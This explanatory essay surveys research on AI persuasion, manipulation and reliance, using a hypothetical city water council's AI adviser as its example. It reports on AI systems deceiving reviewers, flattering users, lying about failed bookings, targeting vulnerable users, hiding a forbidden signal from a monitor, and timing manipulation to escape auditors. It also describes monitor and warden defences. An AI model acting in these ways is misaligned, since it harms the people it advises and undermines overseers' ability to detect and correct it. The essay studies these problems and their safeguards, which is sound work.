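*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion by a chatbot that people were already using, whereas campaign texts come from strangers. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

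The eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into such a conversation.

If 40% of an electorate supported a measure, and every opponent had the open conversation just before voting with nobody countering it, 21% of the other 60% would change sides and the measure would pass with about 53%. The quiet version would raise support only to 40.6%, but it could still matter in a very close vote. If 10,001 people voted independently and each was equally likely to vote yes or no, persuading 1% of the opponents would raise expected support by half a percentage point and the chance of a yes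 majority from 50% to about 84%.

The result is less reassuring about the water council, because the council's adviser has to write about the water system every week. Kalla's chatbot argued only when the policy came up, and many people probably rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot.

*Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have generally accepted that the effects of partisan media fade after one exposure but build up over many. A toy model shows how far this build-up might go. Suppose 6% of the accumulated effect fades each week, roughly the average rate in the months after the debaters experiment. An adviser that added 1 point a week would level off at about 17 points, where the weekly loss equals the weekly gain. One that added 0.15 points a week, which would give about Kalla's 1 point after eight weeks, would level off below 3. An adviser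 dedicated to briefing people on the subject could well be closer to the higher figure, but Kalla's experiment didn't test one.

### When the adviser already has people's attention

People who expect much stronger persuasion can accept most of the sceptics' evidence, because it mainly concerns strangers trying to reach voters. The council's adviser already has the councillors' attention, because they need its briefings for their work. If one argument fails, the adviser can try another the following week.

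It may also reach them by several routes. Suppose a councillor's assistant uses the same AI to summarise residents' letters, a local think tank uses it to draft a report on the pumps, and a colleague asks it what to say in the debate. The councillor then hears the same view from several sources and may mistake it for independent agreement, like the listener in Levy and colleagues' model.

Useful advice also gives people a reason to trust the next piece of advice. If the council ignored the adviser's warning about a water main last spring and the main then burst, members will remember what the repairs cost. As councillors rely on the adviser for more of their work, anyone who checks everything will fall behind colleagues who don't. The adviser could be right almost every time and save its influence for one vote. It wouldn't need to convince anyone of anything absurd, since reasonable people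 might sign the contract anyway.

Questioning the adviser may help less than one would hope. In research that MIT Sloan describes, professionals checked an AI's output by asking questions and pointing out inconsistencies, and the AI often responded with more persuasion. It praised their judgement, spoke of what "we" should do, and risked bringing up contested or weakly supported data that fitted its original conclusion.

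Sceptics can reply that human experts already have all these advantages. Generals, economists and engineers brief politicians, often with a slant towards their own field, and democracies have survived it. This is a good reply as long as advisers disagree and politicians can still follow the argument. It is weaker if most officials consult the same AI system, or if the subject becomes too complicated for anyone to judge without AI.

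Neither side knows how much better at persuasion AI could become. The limit on what the prosecutor could get from a rational judge doesn't apply to a persuader that changes what people want. AI has already beaten champion debaters, so the best human performance isn't the limit either. Tadepalli sees persuasion as a test of whether progress on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to tasks without them. An AI can have software check a million attempted proofs, but it can't practise on a million councillors and see how each one votes. A company with millions of users could learn from their conversations, though it often wouldn't know what people did afterwards.

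### Using AI to guard against AI

People could also have their own AI to warn them of manipulation. In an online exchange with a critic, Christiano argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. Suppose a manipulator drafts twelve messages, predicts how each would affect the reader, and sends the most effective. A defender of equal skill can predict that message's effect and warn the reader.

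The defender sees only the message that arrives, so at first it can't rule out chance. An honest adviser that wrote one message without comparing drafts might happen to produce the most effective of twelve, but the chance of its doing so three times in a row is 1 in 1,728. Christiano expects a defender to notice after a few messages that the errors keep pushing in the same direction.

Christiano's critic worried about conversations on what is right, where neither the reader nor the reader's AI can tell a good argument from a subtly bad one. The AI could predict that a message would change the reader's mind without knowing whether the change was a mistake. Christiano accepted that his claim is less clear if nobody can tell deliberation from manipulation. A councillor's AI could tell her that the operator would cut off 600 households, but it might know no better than she does whether families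 matter more than jobs.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a defender of this kind. In the study, 120 people made four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, how much of their computer to open to a coding assistant, which strategy to present to a board, and which fund to invest in. In two of these, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate. Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and could send them private warnings. The warden couldn't read the first AI's private reasoning or block its messages.

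The AI with a hidden goal got its way 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Some people would have chosen the AI's preferred option anyway, so neither figure measures steering alone, but the drop is large. The warden was a weaker model than the AI it watched. In 16,212 simulated conversations, where AI models also played the people, wardens reduced the success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%. Even much weaker wardens cut it by 21.2 points on average. In these cases, spotting manipulation seems to have taken less skill than Christiano's argument requires.

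The warden helped least in the hiring decision, where success fell by 19 points, a drop that could be due to chance. The water vote is probably more like that decision than the others, because the councillors also have to weigh different kinds of merit against each other.

Wardens also made people doubt honest advisers. When the AI had no hidden goal, people with a warden made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, the warden too often misclassified a discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. If most advisers are honest, a warden can cause more bad decisions than it prevents. Suppose 5 conversations in 100 involve a hidden goal. A warden would prevent about 2 bad decisions (35% of 5) and cause about 8 (8.6% of 95). The two numbers would be equal only if about one conversation in five had a hidden goal.

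That count is too harsh in some ways. In the computer-access task, people who refused to share a whole folder usually offered specific files instead, which did little harm. One bad vote on a water system might also do more harm than many slightly worse decisions. A council could reasonably use a warden for the contract but not for routine briefings.

A simpler defence is to tell people what an AI is trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a test on 60 British policy issues where AI had been especially persuasive. Telling people that the AI was trying to persuade them reduced its effect on all 60, while a label saying only that it was an AI did little. Chen and colleagues likewise found no difference between chatbots that said they were AI and chatbots that claimed to be human. But an adviser with a hidden aim won't disclose it, so somebody else would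 have to discover that aim first.

Competition between AIs could also be a safeguard if the truthful one tends to win. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found no consistent advantage for the truth. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI moved belief substantially in both directions, and people rated it as more informative when it promoted the theory. However, a later correction reversed the false beliefs, and instructing the AI to be accurate made it much worse at spreading them. A rival AI could therefore help a lot if the council heard from it before the vote. If the same company supplied both AIs, they might share the same bias, in which case the second would offer much less protection.

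### What evidence would change minds

Sceptics should change their minds if a field experiment showed that a trusted assistant shifted real decisions by several points and the shift lasted. Researchers could adapt Kalla's design to officials or other professionals, and choose a subject that requires weekly briefings from the assistant. They could also vary what participants wanted at the start, to see whether those initial preferences still affected the decision. For elections, a campaign could use its chatbot in randomly chosen districts and compare the results with those in other districts. Even a one-point swing measured this way would be much better evidence than a guess based on polling errors.

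People who expect decisive persuasion should worry less if such trials keep finding effects near zero as models improve, or if repeated conversations soon stop adding to the effect while most opponents remain unconvinced. Wardens also need a harder test, because Wachowiak and colleagues used an off-the-shelf model that nobody had trained to get past a warden. A single trusted adviser would be much less dangerous if cheap wardens could still halve the success of an AI trained to get past them, over months of advice on questions without a clear right answer.

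## Whether rewarding approval or consent teaches an AI to manipulate

A company could unintentionally train an adviser to manipulate people. Many developers train AI systems partly on people's opinions of their answers, because a computer can't check the answers to most questions. An approval-based objective is a training goal that rewards an AI when people rate its actions highly, accept them or authorise them. Under this objective, the water council's adviser would score well whenever councillors liked a briefing or adopted a recommendation.

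### Three ways to earn approval

The adviser could earn more approval by doing better work, by making the same work look better (for example, by leaving the uncertainties out of a summary), or by changing what the councillors value. It could spend the spring teaching them to care mainly about bills, then offer them cheap plans. A yes vote earns the same reward in each case, so training favours whichever method wins the most approval.

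Everitt, Carey and colleagues analyse this in *Agent Incentives* (2021), using diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. In one example, a system chooses posts to show someone and is rewarded for each click. One path runs directly from the posts to the clicks, because people click on what interests them. Another runs through the person's opinions. The designers want the system to suit people's interests, but it could also score well by polarising people so that they click more predictably. A similar diagram for the adviser would have three paths from a briefing to the council's approval, one through the quality of the plan, one through how good the plan looks, and one through what the councillors care about.

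Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an "instrumental control incentive" over something if it can affect its reward by influencing that thing. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) restate their test in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Such an incentive is possible in a causal diagram only if a chain of arrows runs from the system's action, through that thing, to the reward. If the adviser's makers rewarded it only for forecasting leaks correctly, and checked the forecasts against repair records, the councillors' opinion of the briefings would no longer be part of the chain.

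Such a chain shows only that changing the judges could increase the AI's total reward. It does so if the approval gained afterwards exceeds the approval lost in the meantime, and if the training reward covers a period long enough to count both. Even then, the AI has to try the method during training before it can learn it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) also distinguishes incentives from intentions. Whether an incentive exists depends on what the best-scoring behaviour would gain from controlling something, while an intention depends on why the system chose its behaviour.

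### When the AI has to ask first

Requiring the AI to get consent before acting creates a similar chain. The AI's request affects the person's answer, and that answer determines whether the AI can finish the job that earns its reward.

The AI also chooses when to ask, whom to ask and how to put the question. To get wider powers over the pumps, the water operator could ask on the night a water main bursts, go to the duty manager instead of the council when either can approve the request, and call the change a temporary adjustment.

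The operator can also keep asking. If each weekly request had an independent 10% chance of success, the operator would have a 99.6% chance of getting at least one yes within a year (1 − 0.9^52). That yes might last for decades, even though each refusal lasted only a week. The council could fix much of this by naming who must decide and setting a long wait after a refusal, though the operator would still choose how to word its requests. The operator's makers could instead reward it equally for a yes or a no, but then it would have no reason to explain the proposal properly, which is also the drawback of causal indifference.

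### Fanatics and yes-men

Armstrong's post *Optimisation in manipulating humans* considers an AI that has to satisfy human preferences and can also change them. It would do best by giving people whichever preferences are easiest to satisfy. Armstrong calls a person changed this way an engineered fanatic.

He hoped to detect this by changing the AI's scoring. Suppose the adviser gets 10 points for delivering low bills to a council that wants them, and 8 for delivering public jobs to a council that wants those. If both are equally easy to deliver, the adviser will try to make the council want low bills. If we swap the scores, it will try to make the council want jobs. An honest adviser would leave the council's priorities alone in both cases, so if they shift with an arbitrary change in the scoring, that is a sign of manipulation.

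But the AI could also turn people into yes-men, who agree to anything it suggests. A council of yes-men would suit the adviser under almost any scoring, so swapping the numbers would not expose the manipulation, and Armstrong concluded that his test fails. Turner's test would do better here because it varies what the council wanted at the start, and yes-men would approve the adviser's proposal whatever they had wanted.

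### Which version of the person to satisfy

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which of a person's preferences an AI should serve if it can change them. In their main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if an AI shows him some, he will become a believer and want more. The first showing scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. The total is zero after two rounds and positive from the third, so the AI gains from converting him only if it counts at least three rounds. An AI that counted only one would leave him alone. Oberman's model of advice has a similar threshold of patience.

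Making the AI short-sighted isn't a general solution, however. Clickbait gets clicks at once and disappoints readers later, so an AI would need to look further ahead to learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals and find a flaw in each:

| What the AI tries to achieve | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Satisfy the person at each moment | It pays to make the person easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
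| Satisfy the person as they are at the end | The AI can disregard every earlier objection |
| Satisfy the person's initial preferences | The AI can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Satisfy the preferences they would have had without the AI | The AI can't help them improve on those preferences, and may still influence them badly |
| Satisfy the person at each moment, but leave their preferences to develop as they would have without the AI | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
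| Satisfy the person with the next step only | Some bad influence, such as clickbait, pays immediately |
| Satisfy the one set of preferences that is correct | Somebody has to decide which set that is |
| Do only what every possible version of the person prefers to having no AI | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

Serving someone's initial preferences can even change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. If an AI encourages him, he becomes a poet and hates it. An AI that served only his original ambition would keep encouraging him for the rest of his life.

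The last goal in the table is the most cautious, but it still lets the adviser do some useful work. The adviser could map the leaks, because a council that puts jobs first and one that puts bills first would both rather have an accurate map than none. It couldn't recommend a handover that either council would reject. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a neat solution exists. Their deliberately simple examples show that each goal can fail, but not how often it would. They also point out that people usually manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

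Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an AI built to do what people intend will tend to change what they intend, because this eventually becomes the simplest way to succeed. This could happen even if the AI were truthful, coerced nobody and sought no power for itself. In their simulations, an AI drastically changed people's values even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

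A separate calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose the AI pushes with a strength of 1 in the same direction every time, while everything else pushes with a strength of 10 in a random direction each time. After *n* pushes, the AI has moved the person by *n* and everything else has typically moved them by 10√*n*, so the two are equal after 100 pushes. If the other influences had a strength of 100, it would take 10,000 pushes. The calculation overstates the AI's relative influence, because families, parties and newspapers also push steadily in particular directions.

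Mitelut and colleagues argue that an AI that follows people's intentions won't necessarily keep them in charge of their lives, even if they intend to stay in charge. They say developers must make this a separate goal, which the AI can't trade away for better results. They think AI systems would increasingly have to assess whether people were losing control, and they accept that doing this for everyone would take an impossible amount of computation. The council would also have to trust an AI's assessment of whether the council had lost its influence by trusting AI.

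### Reviewers who accepted more wrong answers

These arguments show which behaviour would be rewarded, but not what AI systems learn in practice. Two experiments from 2024 tested what they learn, using models that were small even for the time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model is trained to produce answers that score well on an automatic stand-in for human judgement. In two of their three tests, the stand-in was a second model trained to imitate people's ratings. In the third, the model wrote computer programs, which scored well if they passed the two easiest checks in a larger set.

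The researchers then hired people to judge the results. Thirty-five reviewers had three minutes to decide whether an answer about a long passage was right, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

| Task | Rise in approval after training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a judge trained on similar questions | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
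| Questions, with a judge trained on general chat ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the share of answers that were actually correct. When the trained model argued for a wrong answer, it invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself. Its faulty programs became harder to read, and could pass all the tests a student wrote while failing many in the full set. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and ran slightly more tests, so they weren't being lazy.

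Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. Those models improved, and their wrong answers misled reviewers far less often. This suggests that rewarding apparent correctness caused the problem, not training in general.

### Targeting the few who can be gamed

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a reward closer to the ones companies can collect for free, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the user. AI models played the users. Within a few rounds of training, a chatbot that initially behaved well was encouraging users to use drugs or commit violence if they liked being encouraged. In another setting, it told users it had booked their tickets when the booking had failed.

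Most people wouldn't reward a chatbot for supporting their addiction, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a group of users in which only 2% would. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. An auditor who read 20 random conversations would have about a two in three chance of seeing no vulnerable users (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also missed the problem.

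Attempts to fix this only partly worked. The researchers added ordinary safety examples, making up as much as 75% of the training data. In the therapy setting, this improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harm. They also had another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about the ticket, but it began asking users whether they really wanted to travel, which was harder to detect.

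Neither experiment showed an AI changing what a real person cares about. Wen's models made bad work look good. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained mostly exploited weaknesses that the simulated users already had. They came closest to changing what users cared about in a setting where users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to talk them into it, because users who tried it had a good time and then gave higher ratings. The researchers call this setting unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten steps to see whether longer-term manipulation would appear, but the training was too unstable to tell.

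### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release.

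According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but trial users liked it, so the company released it.

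This is better evidence that real users reward flattery than a simulation would be, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and called its explanation an early assessment. Sharma and colleagues have since found that users tend to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. The invented evidence in Wei and colleagues' juror experiments is consistent with this.

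OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the matter, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should reduce flattery that people later regret. But an AI that aims at long-term satisfaction also gains from changing what satisfies people, as Bob's case shows. This drawback doesn't apply to OpenAI's other promises, which were to test for sycophancy before each release and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a release even when users like the model.

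### Judging each act in advance

In 2014, Christiano proposed an approval-directed agent, which takes whatever action its overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it at length. This differs from ordinary training in when the judgement applies. An adviser that wants as much approval as possible by December can gain from changing the council in the spring. An approval-directed adviser would judge a plan to change the council's priorities by what the council would think of it in the spring. The council would presumably object, and the plan would get no credit for making the council more compliant by December.

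The overseer still has to see what is wrong with an action. A council might find every step towards a full handover reasonable, as Gabby did when Daphne led her from one option to the next. The adviser's explanation of an action can also mislead the overseer.

A critic doubted that deferring to people was enough, and imagined a superintelligent messiah who truly wants to help his followers and will stop whenever they ask. They trust him so much that they never ask, and they might choose a life of permanent bliss before anyone had thought about the suffering of animals. One reply was that people with such help would be no worse at moral reasoning than people are now, and that any civilisation with improving technology could make the same mistake. Another was that a messiah who obeys an order to stop is much safer than one who doesn't.

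The critic had also claimed that the AI would gain by turning people into yes-men, but withdrew this after a reader questioned whether it applied to an AI judged on each act. The critic still expected the AI to have reasons to corrupt people's judgement, and came to think that limiting the AI's power might help. By the end, the two sides agreed on much. Judging each act in advance removes one reason for the AI to change the person judging it, but can't ensure that the person judges wisely.

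### Removing the incentive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose making the AI ignore any reward it gains by changing people. In their example, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but someone standing beside a river is blocking the short route. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. Farquhar and colleagues instead calculate the robot's reward as though the person stayed there whatever the robot did. Pushing then gains nothing, so the robot takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the robot may take the short route.

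For the adviser, the councillors' priorities would take the place of the person on the path. Its makers would score each briefing as though those priorities had developed without it. They would have to estimate how the priorities would have developed, which experiments alone can't establish over more than one step. The method also assumes that untargeted influence is unlikely to harm the councillors' priorities. In a simulated article recommender, the method slowed the change in users' tastes without noticeably reducing the recommendations' accuracy. But tastes still drifted, because users came to like whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed their tastes somewhat.

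In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned an idea close to Christiano's into a training method and tested it. Ordinary training over several steps credits each action with the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, an action earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The overseer gives that estimate without seeing what happens next, so the AI gains nothing from setting up a trick that would earn reward in a later step.

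In one experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The AI monitoring the summaries almost never objected. With MONA, the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality. But it learned to signal nationality again when the researchers based the overseer's estimate on the decision that another model reached from the summary.

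An AI trained with MONA won't discover good strategies that its overseer can't recognise, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step. Farquhar and colleagues wrote that MONA can't fix sycophancy, where a single flattering answer earns the reward, and they advised against using it on the systems of the time.

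They contrast it with a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues to reduce sycophancy by showing raters a simulation of an answer's consequences. A rater who saw the council's simulated bills five years after the handover would be harder to flatter. But once outcomes affect the reward, the AI can again gain from a multi-step plan, which MONA is meant to prevent. A developer who wants to protect against both flattery and slow steering will probably need to combine methods.

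The choice of rater also matters. Williams and colleagues think paid raters are harder to exploit than users, because the model usually has no information about them as individuals. If engineers in another city rated the adviser's briefings, the adviser would gain no reward by changing what the councillors care about. The engineers could still mistake a polished briefing for a sound one, and they might not share the council's view of how much public jobs matter.

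## How reliance on AI advice can remove the power to refuse it

An adviser trained to win approval may also gain by making people depend on it, because people who rely on an adviser tend to question it less. But epistemic dependence, or relying on another's judgement for beliefs one can't check, isn't obviously a loss. If the council's adviser knows far more about water systems than the councillors do, following its advice may be sensible.

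### Why it can be rational to defer

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) listed things he believed without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He argued that such beliefs can still be rational. A patient has good reason to accept a diagnosis if she has good reason to think that her doctor did the work needed to reach it. She might train in medicine and check, but she couldn't do the same for every subject she has beliefs about. If she tried, her beliefs would be cruder and less reliable than if she had trusted the experts. Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself.

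Experts depend on each other too. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent roughly 50 person-years collecting data. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Nobody could have done the experiment alone, so a rule against epistemic dependence would also forbid much of science.

On his view, a layperson can raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether it is any good. She may have to accept that it isn't, even though it still seems good to her. A councillor who thinks the adviser's repair plan looks too cheap would be in this position.

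A calculation shows why it can make sense for the councillor to defer. Suppose the adviser is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions on the water system, she is right about 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the adviser is right six times out of seven. She will be right 90% of the time if she always follows it, but only 82.5% of the time if she overrules it in a randomly chosen quarter of their disagreements.

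Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects the view this reasoning suggests, that a reliable AI's verdict should replace the user's own reasons altogether. This is partly because the user may know something the AI missed. The councillor might know that one street floods every spring, but assume from the adviser's good record that it had already allowed for this. If she overruled it only in such cases, her interventions wouldn't be random and could improve on its 90%. Lange thinks people should defer by default, but hold back if the question lies outside the area where the AI has been tested, the AI keeps making errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have evidence it probably didn't consider.

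Hardwig also allows a layperson to refuse if the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. The council could reasonably stop deferring if it learned that the adviser's makers also sold the operator. To use these exceptions, people need a source of information besides the adviser.

### Second opinions

Hardwig thought a layperson could check one expert only by asking other experts, which extends the dependence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that outsiders can also watch how rival experts answer each other's arguments, count how many others agree, look at qualifications and interests, and check past results. He cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, which a patient could use without understanding oncology. It found that 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug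 companies.

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence if they aren't independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence to his opinion. Suppose an adviser recommends the operator 80% of the time if it would be better for the city and 20% of the time if it wouldn't. An undecided councillor who hears one recommendation should become 80% confident that it is right. If a second, equally reliable adviser independently agrees, she should become 94% confident, but if it copies the first, she should stay at 80%. More generally, a second adviser's agreement adds no evidence if it would be just as likely when the first adviser was wrong as when it was right.

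If everyone uses the same AI, no one can get a second opinion from another. Buying advice from several AI companies would help, though perhaps not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. When one model graded another's answers, it also tended to accept mistakes it would have made itself.

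Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared three older models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If their errors are equally large, averaging three such forecasts is worth about as much as 1.2 independent forecasts. However, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models can agree unusually often just because some questions are hard for all of them. Part of the 0.77 may also come from surprising events, which make every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Spiro found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to the experienced human forecasters he studied, though his test could easily have missed a small effect.

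### Track records and the skill to notice failure

Goldman thinks past results may be an outsider's best evidence. Only an astronomer can say today whether Santa Fe will have an eclipse on a particular day in 2130, but anyone in the city can look up that day and see. Similarly, the councillors can count how many of the water mains that the adviser called sound have since burst.

They can't check its advice on the handover this way, because the city will make that decision only once and won't see how the public utility would have performed had the city kept it. The council could look at similar cities that kept their utilities, but if every city follows the same adviser, there may be none left to compare. An adviser with a good record on water mains could still mislead the council about the contract.

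Noticing a failure takes skill as well. An engineer who has run the pumps by hand may realise that a pressure reading can't be right, while a colleague who has only read the adviser's summaries may not. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who stayed engaged with the reasoning. A council that loses its skilled engineers can usually hire some from elsewhere, but not if every other council has stopped training them too.

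Many people already treat AI as an authority. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) mentions its use in summarising medical consultations and assessing job applications. These users keep control only if they could find out that they should stop deferring to the AI, and could then manage without its advice.

### A model of growing reliance

Hardwig's layperson decides whether to defer, but in the model Oberman published in August 2026, how much she defers depends on the messages she receives. His everyday example is someone who asks an AI assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them. A year later, the driver still wants to go to the same places but follows every turn and couldn't work out the route alone.

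Let *ε* be the driver's reliance, meaning the share of behaviour that follows the advice. The rest of the time, the driver does what he or she would have done anyway. Reliance changes after each message:

new *ε* = (1 − *δ*) × *ε* + *η* × (1 − *ε*)

Here *δ* is the share of existing reliance that fades each round, and *η* is how strongly the message builds new reliance. Growth slows as *ε* rises, because there is less independent behaviour left to convert. If each message converted 1% of the remaining independent behaviour and 1% of existing reliance faded each round, reliance would level off at 50%.

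Flattering or engaging messages have a high *η*, while a plain answer may have an *η* of zero. A message can also build reliance while recommending exactly what the person was already going to do, so an inspector who looked only for bad recommendations would miss this effect.

### Power as what a person can still guarantee

Oberman measures a person's power by the best result she can guarantee, whatever the adviser says. To calculate it, he assumes that she picks the best plan that doesn't use the adviser's messages, and that the adviser then sends whichever messages are worst for her.

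In the smallest example, a person chooses each round between a hard task that she values at 1 and an easy one that she values at 0. On her own, she would always choose the hard task. If she follows an adviser 30% of the time and it always recommends the easy task, she averages 0.7 per round. More generally, if she follows the advice a fraction *ε* of the time, she is guaranteed an average of 1 − *ε* per round, whatever the adviser recommends.

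A kind adviser would always recommend the hard task, so she would get the full 1 per round. Her guarantee would still be only 0.7, because she couldn't fully protect herself if the adviser changed. Oberman connects this to the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will, even if nobody ever does. Oberman's overall measure of loss adds the damage already done to a person's situation to the fall in her guarantee, then subtracts a credit if the adviser treats her better than the worst one would. For the kind adviser, the credit exactly cancels the fall. This accounts for the benefits Hardwig describes but keeps them separate from whether she could do without the adviser's goodwill.

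Oberman proves that greater reliance never raises a person's guarantee, whatever her goals, provided that the adviser can recommend anything she could have done by herself. An adviser with more influence can then do her at least as much harm as one with less, because it can always imitate the less influential adviser by using the extra occasions to recommend what she was about to do.

### When building reliance pays

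The adviser in the example earns approval each round and can send two kinds of message. An answer earns full approval and builds no reliance. A cultivating message is slightly less useful, so it earns 0.1 less approval, but it converts 1% of the person's remaining independent behaviour into reliance. Reliance also raises approval, because people who defer to an adviser question it less and rate it higher. The model represents this by adding *ε* to the approval in every round, which is an approval weight of 1. Reliance does not fade, and the adviser has a discount factor of 0.95, so it values approval in each round at 95% of approval in the round before.

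One cultivating message at the start lowers the adviser's reward by 0.1 immediately and raises it by 0.01 in every later round. In a session of 15 rounds, the later gains are worth 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴), or about 0.097, which is less than the initial loss. A sixteenth round raises them to about 0.102. The adviser's best strategy is therefore to cultivate in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15.

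Crossing that threshold does little harm by itself, since in 16 rounds only the first cultivating message pays. In a longer relationship, the adviser sends more of them. Reliance rises from zero to 1%, then 1.99%, then 2.97%, and after *k* cultivating messages it is 1 − 0.99^*k*. The model's formulas give these results for different session lengths:

| Rounds before reliance returns to zero | Cultivating messages | Highest reliance |
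|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 1 | 1% |
| 52 | 28 | about 25% |
| No limit | 64 | about 47% |

The adviser cultivates reliance only at the beginning, because reliance built early brings in approval for longest. If the relationship has no time limit, the adviser stops after 64 cultivating messages, when another would gain slightly less approval than it would lose. From then on it always answers plainly, so an auditor who arrived in round 65 would find only helpful answers, even though the person still follows the adviser 47% of the time.

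The result depends heavily on how much weight the adviser gives to future reward. With a discount factor below about 0.909 (0.1 ÷ 0.11), it would never cultivate reliance, however long the relationship lasted. At 0.99, it would do so until reliance reached about 90%. So the same adviser, with the same reward for approval, might behave perfectly in short tests and cultivate reliance during a year of weekly briefings. But it might not learn this strategy in training.

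### What the safeguards limit

Before launch, an inspector could measure how far people follow the advice and check that no single message can change their behaviour by more than that. Every possible message passes this test, because in the model advice affects behaviour only as far as people follow it. Reliance can then grow while each message continues to pass. Oberman proves that the level measured at launch puts no useful limit on the eventual loss unless the inspector also accounts for how far ahead the adviser plans. The result is his response to earlier proposals to make AI safe by confining it or limiting it to answering questions.

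A cap would limit reliance regardless of what happened in the conversations. For example, the council might decide four-fifths of its business without consulting the adviser. In the two-task example, the person's guarantee could then never fall below 0.8. The adviser could still gain by cultivating reliance up to the cap, and the cap wouldn't reverse harm already done. If each week the adviser recommended permanently handing over the water system, a council that followed its advice only 5% of the time would still have a 93% chance of signing the handover within a year, and no cap on later reliance would get the system back.

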